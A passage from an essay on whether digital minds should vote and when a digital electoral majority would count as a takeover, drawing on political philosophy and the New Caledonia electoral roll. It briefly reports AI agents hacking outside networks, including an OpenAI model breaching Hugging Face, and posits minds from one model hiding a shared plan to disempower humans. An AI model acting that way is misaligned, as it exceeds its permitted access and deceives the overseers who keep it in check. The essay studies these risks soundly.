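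A legislature could look for a neutral rule that happens to exclude enough digital voters, such as barring anyone over 120 from voting. If people are emulated when they die, at about eighty, each emulation can vote for forty years, so there are never more than 32 million digital voters and humans stay in the majority. But the rule would not prevent a digital majority if people moved to computers at forty. Digital voters under 120 would then eventually outnumber human voters by more than three to one. The age limit would also be hard to defend to a human whom medicine had kept healthy to 130.

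Other rules require something that digital minds cannot have. "Nobody may vote without a beating heart" mentions neither humans nor computers, but it is neutral only in its wording. In 1910 Oklahoma introduced a literacy test for voters and exempted anyone who could have voted at the start of 1866, along with their descendants. The exemption never mentioned race, but the US Supreme Court struck it down in 1915 because nothing except race explained the choice of date. The heartbeat rule fails the same-rule check for a similar reason, since nobody would take the vote away from a patient who had a mechanical pump in place of a heart.

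### What the argument leaves open

The argument shows only that some possible digital majority would pass neutral tests. Those tests could still exclude every digital majority that is likely to arise. Real digital populations may look nothing like the hospitals' patients. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to favour deleting a digital mind once a newer edition could earn more on the same hardware, and immediately replacing it with a fully mature copy. A workforce run this way would consist mainly of recent, short-lived copies of a few minds. A five-year waiting period would keep nearly all of them off the electoral roll.

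That prediction could fail once the tests are public, because creators could design digital voters to pass them. If a court announced that it would accept digital voters who had lived apart for ten years and whose votes were no more correlated than those of humans, a patient company could aim to produce voters who met both conditions. There would be little to object to if those voters were independent, but they might only seem so, and examiners might not notice.

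Stricter thresholds would reduce this risk, but they would soon exclude human electorates too. A test that required an effective number of at least 1,000 independent voters would reject a typical American presidential election, where the figure is about 400.

Neutral tests may be enough for judging the next few elections. A permanent guarantee would need a principle that excludes digital majorities for some deeper reason and still treats everyone alike. Political philosophy offers several possible principles.

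### Members' control over admission

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political theorist Michael Walzer argued that membership is the first good a political community distributes, and that existing members may decide whom to admit. He compared countries to clubs, which choose their new members but can't stop anyone from leaving. He thought people could not sustain a shared way of life without some control over entry. Any community has this right, whether its members are human or digital. If the current citizens are all human and refuse to admit digital minds, no digital majority will arise.

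However, Walzer attached a condition. Several European countries had brought in guest workers who lived there for years without political rights, and he likened the citizens of those countries to a family with live-in servants. He held that a country could turn workers away, but if it let them live and work under its laws, it had to offer them a path to citizenship. By the same reasoning, humans may decline to create digital minds, but if they run 60 million of them in the country's data centres and tax their earnings, they cannot deny those minds the vote forever.

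The hospitals' patients have an even better claim, because they were citizens before anyone scanned them. Removing them from the roll would be closer to expulsion than to refusing entry, and Walzer denied that a state may expel people who already live there. Someone might reply that an emulation is a new person who only resembles the dead one. But it would then be more like a citizen's child, and countries don't usually vote on whether to admit their citizens' children.

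Walzer's principle also gives new members control over admission, so a digital majority could later use it to turn away human immigrants. The principle therefore protects humans only if they use it early and without exception. By the time a judge has to rule on a digital victory, the country has already admitted the digital voters, and the principle then supports them.

### No electorate can vote itself into being

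The losers might say that the legislature had no authority to admit so many new voters without asking the people. Suppose the country, which has 50 million human citizens and 60 million digital residents, holds a referendum on whether digital minds should have the vote. Humans oppose the proposal by 70% to 30%, and every digital mind supports it. The proposal loses by 35 million votes to 15 million if only humans take part, but wins by 75 million to 35 million if digital minds vote too. Either electorate would vote to keep its own membership, and a further referendum on which electorate to use would raise the same question of who may vote.

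Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Frederick Whelan argued in 1983 that democratic procedures can't solve it, because every vote depends on earlier and "inescapably undemocratic decisions" about who belongs. That seems to help the human side, because humans can appeal to having founded the state, as any other founders could. But then they can't also claim that the human-only roll has a democratic authority that the wider roll lacks. Many parliaments began as assemblies of landowners, but that gave landowners no right to keep everyone else out.

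Robert Dahl considered whether the boundary might be settled by giving everyone affected by a decision a say in it. In 1970 he called this very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he worried about where it led. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in US elections because the results affected them so profoundly.

Robert Goodin would extend the principle beyond national borders. His paper in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman, 2022), a collection of working papers, argues that territorial electorates made sense when people mostly affected their neighbours. Now that people have frequent and deep dealings with others far away, he thinks the same reasoning supports giving some of those others a vote. He also suspects that people who resist wider voting rights are protecting a privilege. Before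 Britain's Reform Act of 1832, a radical newspaper trusted that middle-class men who gained the vote would help workers gain it too, but once those men had it, they were slow to share it.

Under the affected-interests principle, it hardly matters where a digital mind runs. One that runs in a data centre in Iceland but works all day with people in Brazil has a stake in Brazilian law, perhaps a bigger one than some Brazilians who have lived abroad for decades.

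The main rival principle gives a say to everyone subject to the law. In the same collection, Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg find that neither principle excludes AI systems as such, but that an AI would have to meet standards of agency (the capacity to act in the relevant sense) and patiency (having interests that count morally). They are unsure whether any AI ever will. But if 60 million digital minds met both standards, neither principle would give a reason to include only the first million.

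The boundary problem therefore gives humans no exclusive claim. It does suggest that a judge should start from the voter roll as it stood before the dispute, because the judge has to start from some roll and the alternative is to let each side choose its own. That presumption would also protect an established digital electorate.

### Justice between unequal powers

In 1751 David Hume imagined creatures who lived among humans and could reason but were too weak to ever resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we ought to treat them gently out of humanity, but that justice, strictly speaking, would not restrain us. John Rawls kept part of this idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He included a rough similarity of powers among the conditions under which questions of justice arise, so that no one person can dominate the rest.

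Digital minds could upset that balance. Shulman and Bostrom think that, with enough hardware, digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably run at least thousands of times faster than human brains. A large population of them might need nothing that humans could offer. If democratic authority depends on fair terms of cooperation between rough equals, humans might have no duty to obey a government that such minds elected. This principle is neutral because it would also apply to a human group with the same advantages.

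But the principle doesn't apply to the hospitals' patients, who think at human speed and can't copy themselves. Where it does apply, it works against the people it was supposed to help. If justice doesn't govern relations between humans and much stronger minds, those minds do humans no injustice by ruling them, and the humans have no grounds to complain in court. Humans would be the weak creatures in Hume's story. Hume remarked that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans had tempted the Europeans to throw off all restraints of justice toward them.

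Shulman and Bostrom have a similar worry about theories that weight each party by its bargaining power. These theories prevent digital minds from overwhelming everyone else merely because digital minds benefit more from resources. But they come "perilously close" to letting might make right, and they offer no guidance to anyone who wants to help the vulnerable regardless of what they can offer in return.

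Howells-Whitaker and Lazar draw a different lesson from Rawls. They set out four ways to respond if an AI system met his conditions for being a person. Philosophers could also require sentience, give up Rawls's conception of the person, give artificial persons the same rights and duties as humans, or accept artificial persons and rethink what different kinds of person owe each other. They tentatively favour the last. They think identical treatment is hard to justify because artificial persons would differ from humans in personal identity, in what they need to go on existing and in their motives for cooperating.

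Those differences could justify special rules for some digital minds. For example, a mind that can restore itself from a backup risks less in a war than a human does, and the law might take that into account in deciding who may vote to start one. But a neutral law would have to be based on the difference itself, so it would not cover a digital mind that runs on a single computer and has no backups.

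Rough equality may be more useful as something the law maintains. A country could cap how fast voting minds run and how quickly anyone can make them, so that neither the human nor the digital population could dominate the other. But if the caps worked, digital voters would be roughly equal to humans, and this reason for denying them an equal vote would disappear.

### Beings that can copy themselves

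The most alarming thing about a digital electorate is its members' power to copy themselves, so a legislature might rule that nobody who can copy themselves may vote. The rule would also apply to humans with that power. It seems to cover every digital mind, but whether it does depends on what "can" means.

| Who may not vote | AI system that controls its own hardware | Emulation on hardware that blocks copying | Human, once brain scanning exists |
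|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who has copied themselves in the past five years | Barred only if it has made a copy | May vote | May vote, unless they have made an emulation |
| Anyone able to copy themselves at will | Barred | May vote | Barred, if they can afford a scan |
| Anyone whom somebody could copy | Barred | Barred | Barred |

Only the last rule excludes all digital minds, but it also excludes humans in any country that can emulate a human brain, because somebody could copy any citizen there. The legislature might narrow the rule to minds that somebody could copy in under a minute, since a brain scan would presumably take much longer. At first, that would separate nearly all humans from nearly all digital minds. Engineers could then build a digital mind into hardware that takes weeks to read, and that mind would qualify for the vote.

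A rule about ability also needs a better defence than a rule about conduct, because we don't usually take rights away from people for things they could do but haven't done. Most adults could fill in a relative's postal ballot, and they can still vote. But the law sometimes demands more of people whose power is hard to supervise. Many countries forbid judges to hold other paid jobs, however honest they are. A digital mind could accept a similar restriction by moving to hardware that blocks copying and staying there for as long as it wanted to vote.

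That would be a sensible law. It would prevent the fastest takeovers, and if humans could duplicate themselves, they would probably accept it. It would also admit every digital mind that took the bargain, and those minds could eventually become a majority.

### Voting away self-rule

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person cannot be bound by an agreement to sell himself into slavery. The principle of freedom, Mill wrote, "cannot require that he should be free not to be free." We let people make their own choices because we value their freedom, and this choice would end it.

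We can apply the same reasoning to a people. If elections have authority because people are entitled to govern themselves, then no election can authorise a permanent end to self-government. So if humans give the vote to digital minds that will soon permanently outnumber them, that decision is void, and so are any election victories that depend on it. The argument is in one respect stronger than Mill's, because someone who sells themselves into slavery gives away only their own freedom, while a majority that votes to end self-government also gives away the freedom of those who voted against it and of children who had no vote.

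However, unlike a slave, an outvoted citizen still has a vote in the decisions that govern them. In 1948 the people of Newfoundland, which Britain then ran through an appointed commission, voted by about 52% to 48% to join Canada rather than return to self-government. They became roughly one in forty Canadians and received seven of the 262 seats in the House of Commons. Their votes alone would never again decide who governed them, yet hardly anyone would compare the union to slavery. Newfoundlanders gained a provincial legislature with real powers, and they had little reason to expect other Canadians to vote against them as a bloc.

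Whether a people has lost its self-rule also depends on who counts as the people. After 1949 Newfoundlanders could no longer choose to govern themselves alone, but Canadians, who now included them, continued to govern themselves. If digital citizens belong to the people, the people still rules after their party wins. Mill's argument excludes every digital majority only if "the people" means only the humans, which is the point in dispute.

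The argument does work against some narrower acts. If a legislature knew that one company controlled 60 million minds and gave those minds the vote, it would be placing its citizens under a master. A court could hold that no electorate has the power to do this, whether the controlled voters were digital or human.

### New Caledonia's restricted roll

In New Caledonia, a French territory in the South Pacific with about 268,000 people, France has spent decades trying to protect an earlier population from newcomers' votes. France annexed the territory in 1853, and the indigenous Kanak now make up roughly two fifths of the population, partly because of deliberate policy. In 1972 the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, wrote that mass immigration by French citizens should prevent nationalist demands by keeping the balance of numbers favourable.

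Gosselin's report to the French National Assembly, *Rapport sur le projet de loi constitutionnelle relatif à la Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026), traces the restricted roll to the Matignon accords of 1988. The accords ended several years of violence between supporters of independence and loyalists, who wanted to remain French, and provided for a vote on independence in 1998, open only to people who had lived in New Caledonia since 1988. As the date approached, the parties negotiated the Nouméa Accord instead, and 71% of voters approved it. The accord set up a transition of about twenty years, ending with up to three referendums on independence.

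It also led to a special roll for electing the three provincial assemblies and the territory's Congress. At first, new arrivals could join after ten years' residence. In 2007 France amended its constitution to freeze the roll, limiting it to people who had settled by November 1998 and some of their children. French citizens not on the roll could still vote for the president, the National Assembly and their town councils.

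Excluded residents complained to two international bodies. In Gillot v France (2002), 21 French citizens challenged the residence requirements for voting in the referendums, which were ten years for the 1998 vote and up to twenty for the later ones. The UN Human Rights Committee found no breach of the covenant. It accepted that a vote on self-determination may be limited to people with sufficiently strong ties to the territory.

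Py v France (2005) concerned elections to New Caledonia's Congress. The applicant had moved from mainland France in 1995 and did not yet have the ten years' residence required to vote. The European Court of Human Rights indicated that such a long wait would ordinarily look disproportionate, but accepted the rule because New Caledonia had a violent recent history and was moving towards a decision on its status. The court ruled two years before the freeze, when a newcomer could still qualify by waiting.

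New Caledonians rejected independence with 56.7% of the vote in 2018 and 53.3% in 2020. Supporters of independence boycotted the third referendum, held in December 2021 during the Covid-19 pandemic. Turnout fell from 85.7% to 43.9%, and 96% of those who voted rejected independence. The transition had formally ended, but the parties had not agreed on what would replace it, so the frozen roll stayed in force.

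Meanwhile, the share of people on the general roll whom the restricted roll excluded rose from 7.5% in 1999 to 13% in 2007 and 19.9% in 2018 (Gosselin, 2026, *Rapport sur la proposition de loi organique portant régularisation des natifs*). By 2026 it had fallen to 17.1%, or 37,492 people, of whom 10,569 had been born in New Caledonia. Of those born there, 4,145 had customary civil status, a legal status for Kanak people, so a rule meant to protect the colonised population was excluding thousands of its members.

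In January 2024 the French government proposed opening the electoral roll to anyone born in New Caledonia or resident there for ten years. This would have added about 25,800 voters, an increase of 14.5%. Kanak leaders feared that the newcomers' votes would prevent independence. Both houses of parliament passed the bill, and unrest broke out on 13 May. Tjibaou, Peu and Castor, in *Amendement n°CL42*, say the debate on the bill set off a Kanak insurrection. Fourteen people died, and rioters destroyed or badly damaged about 800 businesses. The economy shrank by 13.5% that year. President Macron suspended the reform in June, and his prime minister abandoned it in October, according to PINA's *New Caledonia’s controversial constitutional reform will not go ahead* (2024).

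Negotiators from all the main parties signed a new text at Bougival, near Paris, on 12 July 2025. It would have created a State of New Caledonia within the French Republic, with its own nationality and a wider provincial electorate. Devpolicy's *After Bougival* (2026) describes it as a commitment to promote a draft to supporters at home rather than a binding settlement. The main independence coalition, the FLNKS, soon rejected the text. On 2 April 2026 the National Assembly voted 190 to 107 to reject the constitutional bill without debate, on a motion from Emmanuel Tjibaou, a pro-independence deputy from New Caledonia.

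Provincial elections were already two years late, and France's Constitutional Council had barred any delay beyond 28 June 2026. Parliament therefore passed a narrower law in May that added only people born in the territory to the provincial roll. New Caledonia's Congress supported it by 25 votes to 14, with 13 abstentions. The group that included the FLNKS opposed any change without a full political settlement, while the Loyalists abstained because the law left out voters' spouses. On election day, Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Provinciales : ces natifs qui votent pour la première fois* (2026) reported that the law had added 10,519 people. About 27,000 French citizens, roughly one in eight on the general roll, were still excluded.

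No settlement has replaced the Nouméa Accord. According to Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *L’UPM acte la fin de Bougival et se tourne vers 2027* (2026), the Union progressiste en Mélanésie party declared at a meeting on 29 August that the Bougival agreement belonged to the past. The party wanted future talks to keep the proposed state and nationality, and was watching the candidates for the 2027 French presidential election.

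### How long such a restriction can last

The two international rulings accepted the restrictions as part of a transition that would end. In December 2023 the Conseil d'État, which advises the French government on law, warned that the restriction was, over time, going beyond what the Nouméa Accord required. The minister for overseas territories, Naïma Moutchou, told deputies in May 2026 that nobody who designed the system had intended the electorate to die out gradually. She also worried that some parties might use delay as a strategy, since the roll stayed frozen as long as talks failed.

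French courts have nonetheless upheld the frozen roll. The Constitutional Council ruled in September 2025 that it was constitutional. The communist-led group in the French Senate welcomed the ruling and described the restricted roll as resting on permanent provisions (Sénateurs CRCE, 2025). In December, France's highest civil court rejected a resident's claim under the European convention because the freeze is part of the constitution, which treaties do not override in French domestic law (Cour de cassation, 2025). That decision settles which rule French judges must apply but leaves open whether the exclusion is still fair.

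A cut-off date also becomes harder to defend with each generation. New Caledonia's roll admitted the children of people who qualified in 1998 but not, on that basis alone, their grandchildren. A roll like that eventually runs out of voters. A legislature can prevent this by letting all descendants vote, but then ancestry decides who is eligible. Hawaii once let only descendants of people who lived in the islands before 1778 elect the trustees of an agency serving native Hawaiians. The US Supreme Court struck down that rule in Rice v Cayetano (2000) because it used ancestry as a substitute for race.

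Humans would face the same choice if they froze the roll on the day the first digital mind gained the vote. If only people alive on that day could vote, the electorate would die out in little more than a century. If their descendants could vote too, the law would have to say whether emulations and copies count as descendants. If it excluded them simply because they run on computers, the rule would no longer be neutral.

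### Prior inhabitants or a colonised people

New Caledonia's voting rule made no reference to ethnicity. It let European settlers vote if they had arrived in time and excluded Kanak people who didn't meet its conditions. Formally, it protected prior inhabitants, and humans are prior inhabitants of every country that might admit digital minds. A neutral rule could therefore let whoever lived in a place first limit the political power of those who come later.

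Both international bodies upheld the rule for much narrower reasons. They relied on New Caledonia's process of self-determination, and the European court also cited the territory's history of conflict. Without those reasons, a ten-year wait to vote for a local legislature would probably not have been upheld. France did not let earlier residents of Paris or Marseille close the electoral rolls to newcomers from the provinces, and few people would argue that it should have.

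Digital minds have not colonised humans. If anything, digital minds are closer to the colonised side, because humans would have made them, owned them and put them to work before giving them the vote. The precedent would fit better if a foreign company or government sent digital voters into a small country to outnumber its inhabitants. That would resemble Messmer's plan, and the inhabitants would have a grievance whether the newcomers were digital or human.

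The restriction was also too narrow to support a human claim to govern a whole country. It applied to elections for the provinces and the Congress and to votes on independence, but every adult French citizen could vote in national elections. A country that followed this model might let only long-standing residents vote for some regional assemblies, and perhaps on secession, but digital citizens would still vote for the national parliament and could win a majority in it.

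The reserved assemblies might not stay human either. The hospitals' patients would count as long-standing residents under any rule based on time spent in the country, and many of them would have lived there longer than any human.

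## Arguments for and against reserving government to humans

Neutral tests accept some digital majorities as legitimate, so anyone who wants to guarantee human control has to write the word "human" into the law. Some defend such a rule by arguing that AI systems are not persons, so a digital vote represents nobody. Others say that humans may side with their own kind and need no further reason. Others think that letting AI systems vote is too dangerous as long as nobody can verify what they want. A judge needs to know which argument a ban on digital voters is based on, because a change in the facts could defeat one argument but not another.

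### Whether a digital vote represents anyone

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) starts from the legal distinction between natural persons, such as humans, who have rights because they deserve them, and juristic persons, such as companies, which have rights because it is convenient. The distinction goes back at least to 1250, when Pope Innocent IV wrote that a monastery could hold certain rights, but that these differed in kind from a human's because a monastery has no soul.

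Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argue that a being deserves natural personhood only if it has conscious experience that is unified, lasts over time and includes good and bad feelings. They think today's neural networks are unlikely to be conscious. Even if they were, their experience would not belong to one lasting subject, and this problem grows as developers run AI systems in swarms. On this view, the company's 60 million minds are machines that fill in ballots. The company has in effect voted 60 million times, and its victory would be a takeover even if the law allowed it.

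This argument doesn't assume that humans must rule. Hoel and Aguirre don't dismiss artificial consciousness, and Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, says it would be inappropriate to rule out AI personhood merely because of "silicon". If someone built a digital mind with the right kind of consciousness, this objection to its vote would no longer apply. The hospitals' emulated patients are the obvious candidates. Hoel and Aguirre want developers to use "qualiaphobic" networks, which are designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. If every developer did so, AI systems would remain outside the electorate because engineers had kept them from becoming conscious.

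Some versions of the argument would apply permanently. Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, holds that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. He thinks robot rights are best compared to corporate rights, which have given owners of capital more political influence at the expense of workers and voters. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, traces the American practice of reserving such rights for humans to beliefs about humans' created nature. Legislators in Idaho and Utah apparently held a similar view when they passed their bans, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*.

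In *AIs are not people*, Belrose (2026) argues that AI can never be conscious because anyone can copy, reset and replay software, whereas a living thing learns and forgets irreversibly. This difference doesn't seem to settle the matter. A digital mind on hardware that blocked copying and resetting would also learn and forget irreversibly. And if doctors learned to restore a human brain to last week's state, few of us would conclude that their patients had never been conscious.

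A judge can't rely on laboratory tests alone to determine when the objection no longer applies. Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, point out that a test can measure some property of an AI system, but people still have to decide whether that property amounts to consciousness. If digital voters were about to win an election, the humans making that decision would have a large stake in the answer.

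The security expert Bruce Schneier is more concerned with accountability. His *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (2026) describes a lawsuit against Character.AI by a mother whose fourteen-year-old son killed himself after months of talking to its chatbot. The company argued that the chatbot's words were speech its users had a right to receive, and that it offered a service rather than a product. In May 2025 the judge accepted neither argument. Schneier objects that AI companies call a system's output speech when a state tries to regulate it and the machine's own doing when it causes harm, resulting in "agency without accountability".

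Schneier writes about companies' liability, but his reasoning extends to elections, which he doesn't discuss. He says free speech law presumes a speaker whom others can persuade, shame or jail. A voter who could escape the effects of bad government by restoring itself from a backup would be unaccountable in a similar way. This objection, too, wouldn't apply to digital minds that had something to lose and that courts could punish.

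### Persons who feel nothing

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject the premise that only a conscious being can be a full person. They argue that feelings contribute nothing to the two abilities Rawls requires of a person, acting on a sense of justice and pursuing a good life, so a law that required feelings would draw an arbitrary line. An AI system could have both abilities, feel nearly as much as a human does, and still have no say over the laws it lived under because it fell just below the line.

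Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that giving more rights to beings that feel more would create a caste system. Their example is a person with partial anhedonia, who feels pleasure and pain only faintly. No one thinks such a person should have less of a vote. They add that humans cannot prove their own sentience to everyone's satisfaction either, so demanding proof from an AI would be hypocritical.

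Hoel and Aguirre could answer that a being that feels nothing can't suffer under a bad government and so doesn't need protection from one. The two sides then disagree about whether someone can wrong a being by frustrating its plans if it doesn't mind. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think this is possible, because they hold that welfare matters as something a self-governing agent chooses. I don't think a court could settle that question. But the dispute concerns only digital minds without the right kind of experience. Neither side has given a reason to permanently exclude an emulation that feels as much as the person it came from.

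### Loyalty to one's own kind

In "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006, the philosopher Bernard Williams defended a preference for humans that doesn't depend on their having any special qualities. He accepted that humans may have no particular importance to the universe, but they are important to us, and he saw no higher point of view from which we need permission to care about them. In his view, a woman who says she rescued a stranger because he was a human being has given a complete reason. Williams thought racism was different. "He's white" doesn't explain much by itself, so racists usually back it up with false claims about intelligence or character.

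Williams imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens who study humanity and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until someone removes us. A strictly impartial person might have to agree. Williams thought humans could reasonably resist anyway, and that the question for anyone tempted to help the aliens would be "Which side are you on?"

Of the three arguments, this one comes closest to simply assuming human rule. It would apply even if digital voters were proven to be conscious, independent and kind. It would stop applying only if humans came to see digital minds as their own kind, which could happen quickly if many of those minds were emulations of their parents.

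Loyalty can give humans a reason to oppose a digital majority, but it doesn't by itself make that majority's election victory a takeover. You can want your own country to win a war without thinking that the other country's government is illegitimate. Williams's argument may justify humans in refusing digital minds the vote, or in resisting a government those minds elect, but it doesn't show that the government lacks authority over its own supporters. Digital citizens could also use the same argument to reserve government to themselves.

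Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) gives the best-known argument against favoring humans merely because they are human. Singer argued that people who give more weight to human interests for this reason make the same mistake as racists, who give more weight to the interests of their own race. He asked for equal consideration of interests, which doesn't require identical treatment. For example, he wrote that it is meaningless to talk about dogs' right to vote because dogs can't vote. That reason wouldn't apply to a digital mind that can compare manifestos.

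Singer later replied to Williams that people ask "Which side are you on?" during wars and ethnic conflicts to make doubters look like traitors, and that the question distracts from who is right. Williams's contrast with racism is also weaker than it looks. Many people have treated loyalty to their race as a complete reason, so feeling that a reason is complete is poor evidence that it is a good one.

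Shulman and Bostrom state the objection as a principle of substrate non-discrimination, which holds that two beings have the same moral status if they function alike, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in what they are made of. They hold that the same is true of beings that differ only in how they came into existence. Together, these principles rule out treating an emulation as a lesser being because it runs on a chip or because someone made it. They give less guidance on AI systems with very different minds. Some digital minds might differ from each other more than a human differs from a cat, and different needs can justify different treatment.

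A follower of Williams could accept both principles. Bostrom and Shulman point out that parents may favour their own children while agreeing that other children have equal moral status, and states spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. But if close ties justify special treatment, they will often justify it for digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman note that we may be closer to an AI that works as our assistant or administrator than to a distant human stranger. They also urge anyone who defends a special privilege for humans to look first at how people have used similar claims to justify oppression, and to ask whether this claim resembles a doctrine of racial supremacy.

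### Minds whose aims nobody can verify

According to the argument from danger, humans should keep control for now, even though digital minds may be persons. Hoel writes that AI rights inherently mean a loss of control, because the purpose of rights is freedom from control. A developer can retrain or shut down a product that behaves badly, but could not freely do the same to a citizen. There is already evidence of the danger. Schneier recounts that in July 2026 an OpenAI model hacked into the network of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a poorly controlled experiment. OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed many other cases of their AI agents hacking outside networks.

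Nobody verifies the aims of human voters either, but their aims vary. Suppose that each digital mind has a 1% chance of secretly wanting to disempower everyone else. If 60 million minds differ independently, about 600,000 of them want this, and the other voters can easily defeat them. If all 60 million came from one model and share its aims, there is a 99% chance that none of them wants this and a 1% chance that they all do, in which case they could win the election and carry out their plan.

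This argument would apply equally to 60 million humans who shared one unknown set of aims, so it doesn't assume that humans should rule. It has little force against the hospitals' patients, whose views vary as much as other people's, and it would no longer apply to AI systems once examiners could reliably tell what they wanted. Until then, it supports a ban enacted before the election. It is a much weaker reason to reject a result afterwards, since voters are entitled to elect people whom others consider dangerous. To reject a result, a judge would need evidence that the winners had concealed a plan to take power from everyone else. Without such evidence, danger justifies limits on a digital government, such as joint control of the armed forces, but doesn't make its victory a takeover.

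Bradley and Saad illustrate exclusion with Emma, an emulated human brain who can't vote, own property or choose to enter a binding contract. Her developer also doesn't let her form political views, because it wants a product that offends no customers. Bradley and Saad consider this wrongful disenfranchisement, because a rational agent with abilities like hers has a significant interest in having a say in the rules she lives under.

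They also consider the defence that treating Emma well would put humanity at risk. They are sceptical by default, because people have often committed atrocities against outsiders to benefit their own group, but they don't rule it out. Governments quarantine innocent people during epidemics, so the defence is more plausible for a temporary loss of the vote than for some of the other things Emma's developer does, such as erasing her memories and deleting her copies.

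Like a quarantine, a ban on AIs in government that is justified by danger should end when the danger has passed. But the people who decide whether it has passed would lose power by saying so. New Caledonia's frozen electoral roll was meant for a transition but outlived it because the parties couldn't agree on what came next. Lawmakers should therefore state in advance what evidence would end the ban, and let someone other than the government judge that evidence. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AIs may be owed compensation for restrictions that protect the public, and that society could pay it once strict safety measures were no longer necessary.

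### Rights without an equal vote

Some proposals would protect digital minds without letting them outvote everyone else. The table shows how these proposals would apply to the invented election, which the company's party won by 60 million digital votes to 50 million human votes.

| Arrangement | Does it assume human rule? | Effect on the digital victory |
|---|---|---|
| Rights without votes | Yes, if it is permanent | Taking office on digital votes would be a takeover |
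| 15% of a vote for each digital mind | No, if the fraction reflects doubt about personhood | Reverses it, by 50 million to 9 million |
| Reserved seats for humans | Only if they are a majority of the seats | Limits it, unless humans hold the majority |
| Human veto | Only if it covers all legislation | Limits it |
| Separate governments | No | Limits it to digital citizens |
| Reversible off-switch | Only if humans alone control it for good | Limits it, unless someone suspends voters to change the result |

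Children and foreign residents can own property and sue without being able to vote in national elections. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer to solve practical problems and can split up. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein defend one such package of rights, which would let advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for harm, because an AI that can gain by trading has less reason to fight.

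Governments are already considering something similar. In *Should AIs be people too?*, Brakel (2026) reports that President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed "non-human corporations" in the Financial Times in June 2026. Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring a type of company run entirely by an AI agent.

Hoel fears that AI-run companies would give AI systems political power without the vote. American companies can spend money to influence elections, so an AI that ran one could use its money to campaign for further rights. If digital minds came to own most of the economy, humans might decide very little even if only they could vote. Digital minds would have their own complaint, since they, like Walzer's guest workers, would live permanently under laws they had no part in making.

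A fractional vote is meant to reflect uncertainty about whether an AI system is a person. If experts thought the chance was 15%, the law could give the system 15% of a person's rights. Schwitzgebel argues in *Debatable AI Persons* that this would be hard to run, because nobody could justify the exact percentage and the law would be full of loopholes. For example, if courts also reduced the penalty for cheating a "15% person" to 15%, cheating would be profitable unless the full penalty was more than six times the gain. In elections, copying creates a further problem. The 60 million minds would start with only 9 million votes between them, but if they doubled every month, their votes would match those of the 50 million humans in about two and a half months.

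### Reserved seats, vetoes and separate governments

A law could reserve a minority of the seats for humans, which would guarantee them a voice without requiring that they govern. Zimbabwe's constitution did this for white voters, a small minority, at independence in 1980, giving them 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house. Parliament abolished those seats in 1987.

Fiji went much further. Britain had brought Indian labourers to the islands from 1879, and by the 1980s people of Indian descent slightly outnumbered indigenous Fijians. In April 1987 a coalition with an indigenous leader, which relied mostly on Indo-Fijian votes, won the general election. The army overthrew the new government a month later in the name of indigenous rights. The 1990 constitution reserved the office of prime minister and 37 of the 70 seats in the lower house for indigenous Fijians. Many Indo-Fijians emigrated,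 and a new constitution in 1997 dropped the guaranteed majority.

Fiji is a poor comparison for the company's 60 million minds, because Indo-Fijians had lived in the country for generations and nobody had created them to win an election. The takeover in Fiji was the coup rather than the election before it, so the case is more relevant to what might happen if humans reserved government for themselves after losing an election to long-settled digital citizens.

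A human veto over some laws would let a digital majority govern while preventing it from, for example, abolishing the payments that humans live on. It would protect humans from the first day, whereas a veto for any group that keeps losing would protect them only after repeated losses. Although humans could not pass laws with a veto, a veto over all legislation would let them keep every law that already favoured them, including any that denied digital minds property or protection from deletion.

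Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise the more radical possibility that humans and artificial persons could live under separate constitutions, much as nations do, with agreed rules between them. They ask, but don't answer, whether a human could choose to join the other side's constitution. Under this arrangement, a digital party could win every digital election without governing any humans. But the two populations would still compete for the same land and electricity, and if they couldn't agree how to share them, the stronger side might take what it wanted.

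### A reversible off-switch

Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark have warned that rights for AI could make it harder to shut down a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that under US law even a natural person's rights must be balanced against other people's safety. They argue that permanently deleting a mind would be hard to reconcile with its right to go on existing, but that it could be suspended with its complete state stored. The law could allow suspension in almost every case where safety required it, they argue, with regular reviews of whether the danger had passed.

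Alexander and Simon also think rights might make shutdown easier, because an AI that expects fair treatment has less reason to resist. They compare shutting down such an AI to arresting a cooperative suspect, which takes more paperwork than clearing a minefield but is much less dangerous. They don't recommend building AI systems that would qualify as natural persons, and they offer the off-switch as a second-best plan in case someone builds them.

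If digital minds can have rights and still be subject to an off-switch, the need for an off-switch is not a sufficient reason to deny them legal personhood. Whether an off-switch is compatible with free elections depends on who controls it. In the invented election, an official could change the winner by suspending just over 10 million of the company's voters the day before polling. To keep elections free, a court would have to approve each suspension on evidence about the mind concerned, and minds would need a way to vote before being suspended.

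The opposite problem would arise after a digital victory. If the new government could disable the switch, the switch would no longer protect humans. If humans alone kept permanent control of it, they could switch off any government they disliked, so digital citizens would hold office only as long as humans allowed. Humans and digital citizens would have to share control, perhaps by requiring a human judge and a digital judge to agree before anyone used the switch.

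## Reaching a verdict: three invented elections

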